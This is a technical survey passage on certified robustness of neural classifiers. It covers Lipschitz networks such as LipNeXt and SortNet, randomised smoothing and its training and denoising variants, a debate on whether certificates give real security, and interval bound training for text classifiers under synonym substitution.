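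LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of 75% of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves the length of every vector and, away from zero, the distances between nearby vectors. The usual activation in these networks is MaxMin, which replaces a pair of values with their maximum and minimum. Taking the absolute value of 50% of the channels is equivalent to MaxMin, up to a rotation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the 75% version reached 73.2% certified accuracy, compared with 72.7% for MaxMin.

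### Losses that enlarge the margin

A Lipschitz constant of one makes certificates easy to compute but doesn't guarantee that they are large. Training with plain cross-entropy does too little to produce the margins that large certificates need. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and still 0.51 at a margin of 0.4, although an image with the latter margin is certified at a radius of 72/255. Training would reduce an ordinary network's loss by scaling up its weights, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents this.

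The usual remedy is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score and divide all scores by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy, then multiply the result by t. With an offset of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.40 at a margin of zero, 0.07 at 0.4 and 0.002 at 0.8. Raising a margin to the required level therefore reduces the loss substantially, but raising it much further reduces the loss very little. LipNeXt uses a variant called EMMA, which adjusts the offset to focus on the closest competing class.

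Another approach rewards increases in every margin without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity, because a 1-Lipschitz network can't have large margins on all images at once. They support this with a lower bound on the average margin loss, which rises as the network's ability to fit arbitrary labels falls. The bound also depends on the error rate and is uninformative when that rate is close to zero, so it is more relevant to ImageNet than to easy datasets.

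Their logit annealing loss uses an offset and a temperature, but also multiplies the loss by

(1 − p)^β

where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. In the example above, with β = 2, this factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.0003 at 0.8, so images with ample margins almost stop influencing training.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with the new loss, compared with 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.275 with the unlimited reward. The new loss also spread the radii more evenly than the unlimited reward did. On ImageNet, it raised an earlier network's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the larger BRONet gained 0.6 percentage points of standard accuracy but lost 0.5 points of certified accuracy at 108/255.

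### Results for LipNeXt

The table below compares networks trained without generated images. Certified accuracy is for ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
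| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

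At about the same size, LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than BRONet at every radius. An older network, AOL, still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 (49.0%), but its standard accuracy is only 71.6%. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved every result except certified accuracy at the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, which fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset.

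More training images largely fixed the problem. Hu and colleagues added images made by a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. This raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. BRONet reached 54.5% at 108/255 with generated data, so the extra images mattered far more than the choice between the two architectures. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% standard accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. On CIFAR-100, a model of the same size reached 63.6% standard accuracy and certified accuracies of 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3%.

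On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and for radius 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing. LiResNet, in the first row, is an earlier network whose training penalises large layer Lipschitz constants instead of fixing them at one.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Standard, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
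|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt leads by eight points at radius 1, but it has about forty times as many parameters as the network it beats, so the lead is little evidence of which design is better at equal size. At radius 36/255, two million generated images helped the small BRONet reach slightly higher certified accuracy than the LipNeXt with a billion parameters. Hu and colleagues didn't report ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images, which might well improve it too.

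### SortNet and the ℓ∞ distance

These ℓ2 certificates are of little use at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 because, on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball must have a radius of about 1.74 to contain the ℓ∞ ball. A network can instead have a Lipschitz constant of one under the ℓ∞ distance. Its certified radius is half its margin, since changing the input by ε can lower one score and raise another by at most ε each.

For an affine layer, this constraint means that the absolute values of each neuron's weights can add up to at most one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that this severely limits ordinary networks, whatever activation they use. One example is a classifier that must detect whether any of d inputs is 1 when the others are 0. The average of the inputs satisfies the constraint, but a single 1 raises it by only 1/d, which gives a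 radius of 1/(2d). The maximum also satisfies the constraint and rises by 1, which gives a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues showed that no network of constrained affine layers and ordinary activations can achieve a radius larger than 1/(2d) on certain datasets of this kind.

SortNet therefore builds sorting into every neuron. Each neuron adds a bias to each input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. For ρ = 0.5 and absolute values of 4, 2 and 1, the neuron outputs 2 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.625. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so training drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. In the example, this gives 4 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 1 an eighth of the time, so the average is also 2.625.

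On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.39%, higher than the 35.84% that Melis and colleagues reported for AD-CERT. Its standard accuracy of 54.84% is also about a percentage point higher. Computing SortNet's certificates for the whole test set took about eight seconds. De Palma calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this radius and leaves the radius out when comparing the progress of ReLU networks.

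SortNet falls behind AD-CERT at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best SortNet, which had a small ordinary network on top, had a certified accuracy of 56.94%, about 8 points below AD-CERT, and a standard accuracy of 67.72%, about 11 points below. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, SortNet certified 18.18%, ten points below AD-CERT. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports a similar gap on ImageNet64 and finds that specialised architectures had the better trade-off only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

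SortNet is weaker at 2/255 because the network itself is less accurate, not because its certificates are loose. The version tested at that radius resisted a PGD attack on 57.83% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point to its certified accuracy. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that SortNet's layers are fully connected, without the convolutions that help ordinary networks recognise the same pattern in different places. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding convolutions in future work.

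LipNeXt's ℓ2 results allow a rough comparison with SortNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, because on CIFAR-10 an ℓ2 ball of radius 111/255 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The largest LipNeXt certified 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so it would probably certify about 55% at the ℓ∞ radius. That is close to SortNet's result, although LipNeXt trained for ℓ2 distance and used generated images.

### How much accuracy the constraint costs

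Lipschitz networks have long been less accurate than ordinary ones because they are required to have large margins and use only layers whose constants are easy to control. A Lipschitz constant of one doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant brings the constant down to one without changing any prediction, but it doesn't enlarge the certified radii.

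The ImageNet results suggest that the margins account for much of the loss in standard accuracy. The LipNeXt with two billion parameters had a standard accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, although both versions have the same architecture and Lipschitz constant.

Making these networks larger can improve both standard and certified accuracy. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from about 64 million to a billion parameters. Standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

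More data also helps, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Scale seems to restore standard accuracy more readily than robustness at large radii. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised its standard accuracy by 4.5 points, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by only 0.9.

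## Training on noisy images for randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates without restricting the network's layers, unlike methods that keep its Lipschitz constant at one. An ordinary network, called the base classifier, labels many noisy copies of the image, and the most common label becomes the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large an ℓ2 radius this guarantees when the noise is Gaussian. The proof works for any base classifier, but the radii are useful only if the classifier labels most of the noisy copies correctly, and ordinary training doesn't achieve that.

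### The Gaussian theorem

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives its most common answer on a random noisy copy. If p is above 1/2, then

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A probability of 0.6 gives only 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13.

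To see where the formula comes from, suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker moves the image a distance d. The noisy copies move with it. The proof uses no other information about the base classifier, so it has to cover the worst one that fits. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, identifies this worst case as a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For a share p of the original copies to land on the "cat" side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the move, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − d, and the share of "cat" votes is

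Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This bound stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, moving the image by 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 91% of the votes, and moving it by 1.16 leaves "cat" with at least 50%.

The base classifier could be the flat-boundary classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same probabilities.

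Knowing the runner-up's probability q as well can help. The full theorem gives a radius of σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If "cat" gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the simple formula certifies nothing, but the full one gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the full formula requires confidence bounds that hold for all the classes at once, and that these bounds become loose with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The paper tightens them by pooling the unlikely classes into one.

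### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%, and use it in place of p in the formula. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. When the network predicts the class for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, using the bound instead of 0.99 lowers the radius by only about 0.02 at σ = 0.5.

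Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p at a failure rate of 0.001 is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. For 10,000 copies, the cap is 3.2σ. A classifier with σ = 0.25 therefore can't get a certificate at radius 1 with either number of copies, however good it is.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a 2018 graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

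Park and colleagues avoid sampling at test time by training a second network to predict the vote shares in a single pass. They subtract a safety offset, measured on held-out images, from the predicted share of the top class and compute the radius from the result. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling. The guarantee is weaker than that of direct sampling, which gives a valid bound for any image. Their failure rate is an average over images from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and an attacker's images need not come from that distribution.

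### Why the base classifier needs noisy training

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, which is 24 times the radius of 1.16 in the example above. A network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to classify these noisy copies correctly.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on clean images with networks trained on noisy ones, certifying both with the same sampling procedure, at σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy, which at radius 0 is the share of images for which sampling proves that most noisy copies get the right label.

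| Dataset | Training images | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Clean | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Noisy | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

After clean training, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier does worse than one that always gives the same answer.

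Lin and colleagues also report a method that certifies 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 without noisy training. It replaces sampling with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear around the image. But when noisy copies are sampled directly, a clean-trained network labels most of them correctly for only about 8% of images, so the 81.1% can't be for the same smoothed classifier. The sampled figures are safer to use, because the method's error bound covers only a step after the linear approximation and assumes that the noise changes the scores little.

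The simplest remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to every training image, usually with the same σ as in certification. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Sun and colleagues, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered standard accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 36.5%. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from zero to 23.8%. Images with more pixels stay recognisable under more noise, which helps on ImageNet. With Gaussian augmentation alone, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

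### What each training method adds to the loss

If qᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on the i-th noisy copy, Gaussian augmentation minimises

average of −log(qᵢ)

This loss treats each noisy copy as a separate training image, but the certified radius depends on the network's predictions across all the copies of an image. Later methods therefore add a component that uses these copies together.

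SmoothAdv, from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. Its attack looks for the image within a given ℓ2 distance that maximises

−log(average of qᵢ)

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose an attacker can either lower the correct probability to 0.4 on both of two noisy copies, or leave one at 0.9 and lower the other to 0.01. The first attack does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because it lowers the average to 0.40 and the second only to 0.455. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the negative logarithm, so it ranks the attacks correctly, with losses of 0.92 and 0.79. Averaging the negative logarithms instead gives 0.92 and 2.36, so the less harmful attack gets the higher loss.

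In each training step, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise samples per image and uses them to estimate the gradient for several PGD steps that move the image. It then adds the same samples to the moved image and trains the network on the results. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it raised it from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it prepares the network for attacks on single images rather than for a vote over noisy copies.

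MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, needs no attack. It puts the certified radius itself into the loss:

loss = −log(average of qᵢ) + λ × max(target radius − certified radius, 0)

The second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right, and λ sets its weight. MACER computes the radius from the averaged probabilities because counting votes would give no gradient, as a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no votes. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and an average of 0.9 for the correct class, this radius is 0.64. If the target radius is 1, the penalty is 0.36λ. The penalty falls to zero once the average reaches 0.977, so this term no longer encourages a larger radius. Because MACER doesn't use an attack, it took 39% less time to train on ImageNet than adversarial training.

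Consistency regularisation (Jeong and Shin, 2020) penalises a network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image. If two copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, with "dog" taking the rest, the votes are split. If both give 0.6, the average is the same but both votes go to "cat". The penalty alone would also favour a network that gives every class the same probability on every copy. The method therefore also pushes the smoothed output away from a uniform distribution, as described in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

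Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS, a 2023 method, uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues built the training method in the last row to test the average certified radius as a measure of robustness.

| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
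| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Every method beats plain Gaussian augmentation at radius 0.5 and above. None does better at radius 0, and at 0.25 they are about equal or worse.

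Another way to steady the votes is to average the scores of several networks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models how the correct class's lead varies under noise. If k networks differ only in their random seeds and the correlation between their responses to the noise is ζ, averaging multiplies the variance of the lead by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. With ten networks and ζ = 0.5, this factor is 0.55. If one network's average lead is one standard deviation above zero and the variation is roughly normal, p rises from 84% to 91%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.67. In experiments, ensembles of three to ten networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. Each noisy copy must go through several networks, but stopping early on clear cases reduced the average certification time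 by a factor of up to 55 when the radius was fixed in advance.

### Removing the noise before classification

All these methods require retraining the classifier. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and others proposed in 2020, instead places a denoiser in front of a classifier trained on clean images. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form one base classifier.

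Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at many different levels, so they suit this task without any further training. They expect a noisy image in the form

√α × image + √(1 − α) × standard Gaussian noise

where α is smaller at noisier levels. To match noise of standard deviation σ, the program finds the level where (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α. For σ = 1, this gives α = 1/2. These models use colour values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and the resulting radius also has to be halved.

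Diffusion models usually generate an image in hundreds of small steps. For certification, estimating the clean image directly in a single step is faster and works better. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that each further step adds noise that can only destroy some of it.

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this approach certified 71.1% of the images, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method, without changing any weights in either network. Part of the gain comes from scale. Each of the 10,000 noisy copies goes through both networks, which have 857 million parameters in total, and the classifier was trained on more data than the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues. The approach does worse at large radii, certifying 13.1% of the images at radius 3 compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.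 Sampling may explain some of this, because using 10,000 copies caps the certified radius at 3.2 for σ = 1. An image must then get the same answer on all but about three copies to be certified at radius 3.

Imperfect denoising is another limit. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the denoised image differs from the original by an amount proportional to the noise level and to the error in the estimated noise. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on denoised images made harder to classify. They add random noise to a training image, denoise it, and compute which change to the noise would raise the classifier's loss. They then take one step in that direction,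 denoise the image with the altered noise, and train the classifier on the result with the correct label, leaving the diffusion model unchanged.

The table compares four of these methods on ImageNet. Standard accuracy is for the version used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
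| Ensemble (Horváth and colleagues) | 65.6% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Diffusion, unmodified (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned on damaging noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The lead at radius 0.5 could be due to chance, but the leads at radii 1 and 3 over the unmodified version are probably real. The fine-tuned classifier was much smaller, with 87 million parameters instead of 305 million, and its unmodified version certified only 62% at radius 0.5. For comparison, the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% at radius 1, though its guarantees hold with certainty and take a single pass.

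On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned version reached 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' version reached 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. Lin and colleagues list 74.0% at radius 1.0 for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise. When the noise differs between directions, the protected region is generally not a ball, so UCAN's radius may not be comparable with the others.

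Raising certified accuracy further can still lower standard accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), voting over five denoised versions of a noisy image raised certified accuracy but lowered standard accuracy, compared with using one version. The vote makes the classifier correct more often on images it usually gets right.

These ℓ2 results also give certificates for small ℓ∞ radii. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so the fine-tuned network of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of at least 65.5% at 2/255, with a standard accuracy of 91.2%. The competition's CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and a standard accuracy of 83.54%. Smoothing therefore matches CNN-7's certified accuracy with a far more accurate classifier, although the guarantee is probabilistic and the classifier was also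 trained on many additional photographs. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' best network certified 23.1% at radius 1.75, far below SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255.

### What the average certified radius rewards

Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, and argue that this metric has distorted real training methods. The radius grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

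They found that every more elaborate method produces more images with p near 1 than Gaussian augmentation does, but also more with p near 0. The gradients also shift towards easy images. The average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard image in Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as large in CAT-RS.

To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to get a high average certified radius, they made three changes to Gaussian augmentation. They discarded training images with low p after a warm-up period, sampled images with large radii more often, and replaced random noise with noise of the same length that made the network misclassify them. This gave the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at every noise level tested, including 0.844 at σ = 1.0, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, it also lowered standard accuracy from 68.7% to 59.3%. A face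 recognition system trained this way could have a high average certified radius without ever learning to recognise certain faces.

Still, the flaw in the measure does not fully explain the higher scores. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2%, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Most of the loss in standard accuracy at that noise level came from the adversarial noise.

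They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels, as Carlini and colleagues did, along with the distribution of p over the test set. Hedayatnia and colleagues still use the older measure, and report a record of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. With their 10,000 copies no image can exceed 3.2, so drawing more copies would probably raise the record without changing the network.

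### Whether certificates provide security

*Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that certificates of every kind may provide "more security theater than actual security". Whoever runs the system doesn't know the correct label, and an attacker who moves an image far enough into the wrong class can get a certificate for the wrong answer. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether someone has altered the image. If attackers can see the radii, they also learn where not to look for adversarial examples. An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against a rotated image or a perturbation that is small by some other measure.

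Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. They also reject the defence that certificates are still only for specialists, because people who don't know the limits will eventually rely on them.

The definition of the certificate gives a stronger reply. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε. The original image then lies within that radius, so it would have received the same answer. The answer may be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the mistake. If certified accuracy is 71% at radius 0.5, an attacker limited to that distance must fail on about 71% of images, even if the defender can't tell which ones have been altered.

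Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant if the attacker keeps within the certified distance, but they doubt whether real attackers do. For physical attacks, this doubt is well founded. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows changes of about 8/255 to each of 1,000 pixel values. A sticker that changes the same 1,000 values by half their range produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 16, more than five times the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

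## Interval training for text classifiers under word substitution

The certificates described so far are for images, where every colour value can change by a small amount. A certificate for text starts from a list of permitted changes instead of a distance, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing "great" to "awful" reverses the meaning of a review, while replacing half of its words with synonyms may leave the meaning intact. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word with a near-synonym, and trained classifiers on interval bounds that cover all the resulting sentences. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to a few substitutions of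 words or single characters.

### Why an unrestricted box certifies nothing

A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. The rest of the network computes with these vectors, so interval bounds can start from them. The smallest box containing the embeddings of all a word's permitted replacements runs from their lowest value to their highest in each coordinate.

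If the attacker may use any word in the vocabulary, this box contains every word's embedding. With the same box at every position, the bounds cover every sentence of the same length as the input, so only a classifier that gives all of these sentences the same label could be certified.

Limiting the number of replacements doesn't by itself shrink the interval box. An attacker who may change only one word of a twenty-word review can choose any of the twenty, so the box must cover substitutions at every position. It therefore also contains the sentences in which all twenty words change at once.

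Allowing only synonyms as replacements makes the box much smaller but still leaves far too many sentences to check one by one. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10^31 permitted versions per review and a maximum of 10^271.

### Choosing the synonyms

Jia and colleagues adapted their synonym sets from an earlier attack. Each word's candidate replacements are those of its eight nearest neighbours that lie within a set distance in a "counter-fitted" embedding space, which places antonyms far apart. At test time, a language model also rules out replacements that make the text much less probable. Training ignores this filter, so the network trains against a larger set of perturbations than it faces at test time. The attacker can only use candidates for the original word, not candidates for its replacement, which stops the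 meaning from drifting through a chain of near-synonyms.

Giving all the words in a group of synonyms the same embedding would make substitutions harmless without the need to compute bounds, but near-synonyms form long chains that can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

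### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional embeddings and the sentence is "this great film".

| Word | Embedding | Permitted replacement | Its embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | (0, 0) | none | – |
| great | (3, 1) | fine | (1.5, 0) |
| film | (1, 1) | movie | (0, 0) |

The classifier adds the three embeddings, and the margin for "positive" is the first coordinate of the sum minus the second. The original sentence has a sum of (4, 2) and a margin of 2. The other three permitted sentences have margins of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the classifier is robust.

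Interval bounds fail to prove this. The box for "great" runs from 1.5 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. Its worst corner is (1.5, 1), which adds only 0.5 to the margin, although "great" adds 2 and "fine" adds 1.5. The worst corner of the box for "film" is (0, 1), which subtracts 1, although "film" and "movie" both add 0. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.5, which comes from two corners that are not embeddings of real words.

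To reduce this loss, Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the fixed, pretrained embeddings and the box. The layer multiplies each embedding by a learned matrix and applies a ReLU. In the example, it could turn (x, y) into

(ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x))

"Great" then becomes (2, 0), "fine" becomes (1.5, 0), and "film" and "movie" both become (0, 0). Every sentence has the same margin as before, but the boxes are much smaller. The box for "great" runs from 1.5 to 2 in one coordinate and has no width in the other, while the box for "film" is a single point. The lower bound on the margin rises to 1.5, which equals the true minimum over the allowed substitutions.

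The program has to apply this layer to each word before it computes the box. If it computes the box from the original embeddings and then passes it through the layer, the bound in the example is −0.5 again. When Jia and colleagues left the layer out or computed the box too early, a convolutional network never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the IMDB development set. The same kind of network reached 74.2% on test reviews when they applied the layer first.

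### Carrying the intervals through the network

Averaging and convolution are affine, so the rules for images also apply to them. Other text networks, such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), multiply quantities that both vary within the perturbation set. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a memory, which it multiplies by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep. The lowest and highest values of a product occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the program computes the four products of the ends and keeps the lowest and highest. For example, multiplying the interval from −1 to 2 by the interval from 3 to 4 gives the interval from −4 to 8.

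Attention compares the vectors of different words to get a score for each pair, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The weight of word c is

exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

It reaches its upper limit when word c has its highest possible score and all the other words have their lowest, and its lower limit in the opposite case.

Training mixes the ordinary and interval losses, as for images, while the boxes grow from single points to full size. Backpropagation also adjusts the word layer, which shrinks the boxes around synonyms. Starting at full size lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points, a much smaller drop than the total collapse that Gowal and colleagues saw on MNIST. A pass over the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

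### Results on IMDB and SNLI

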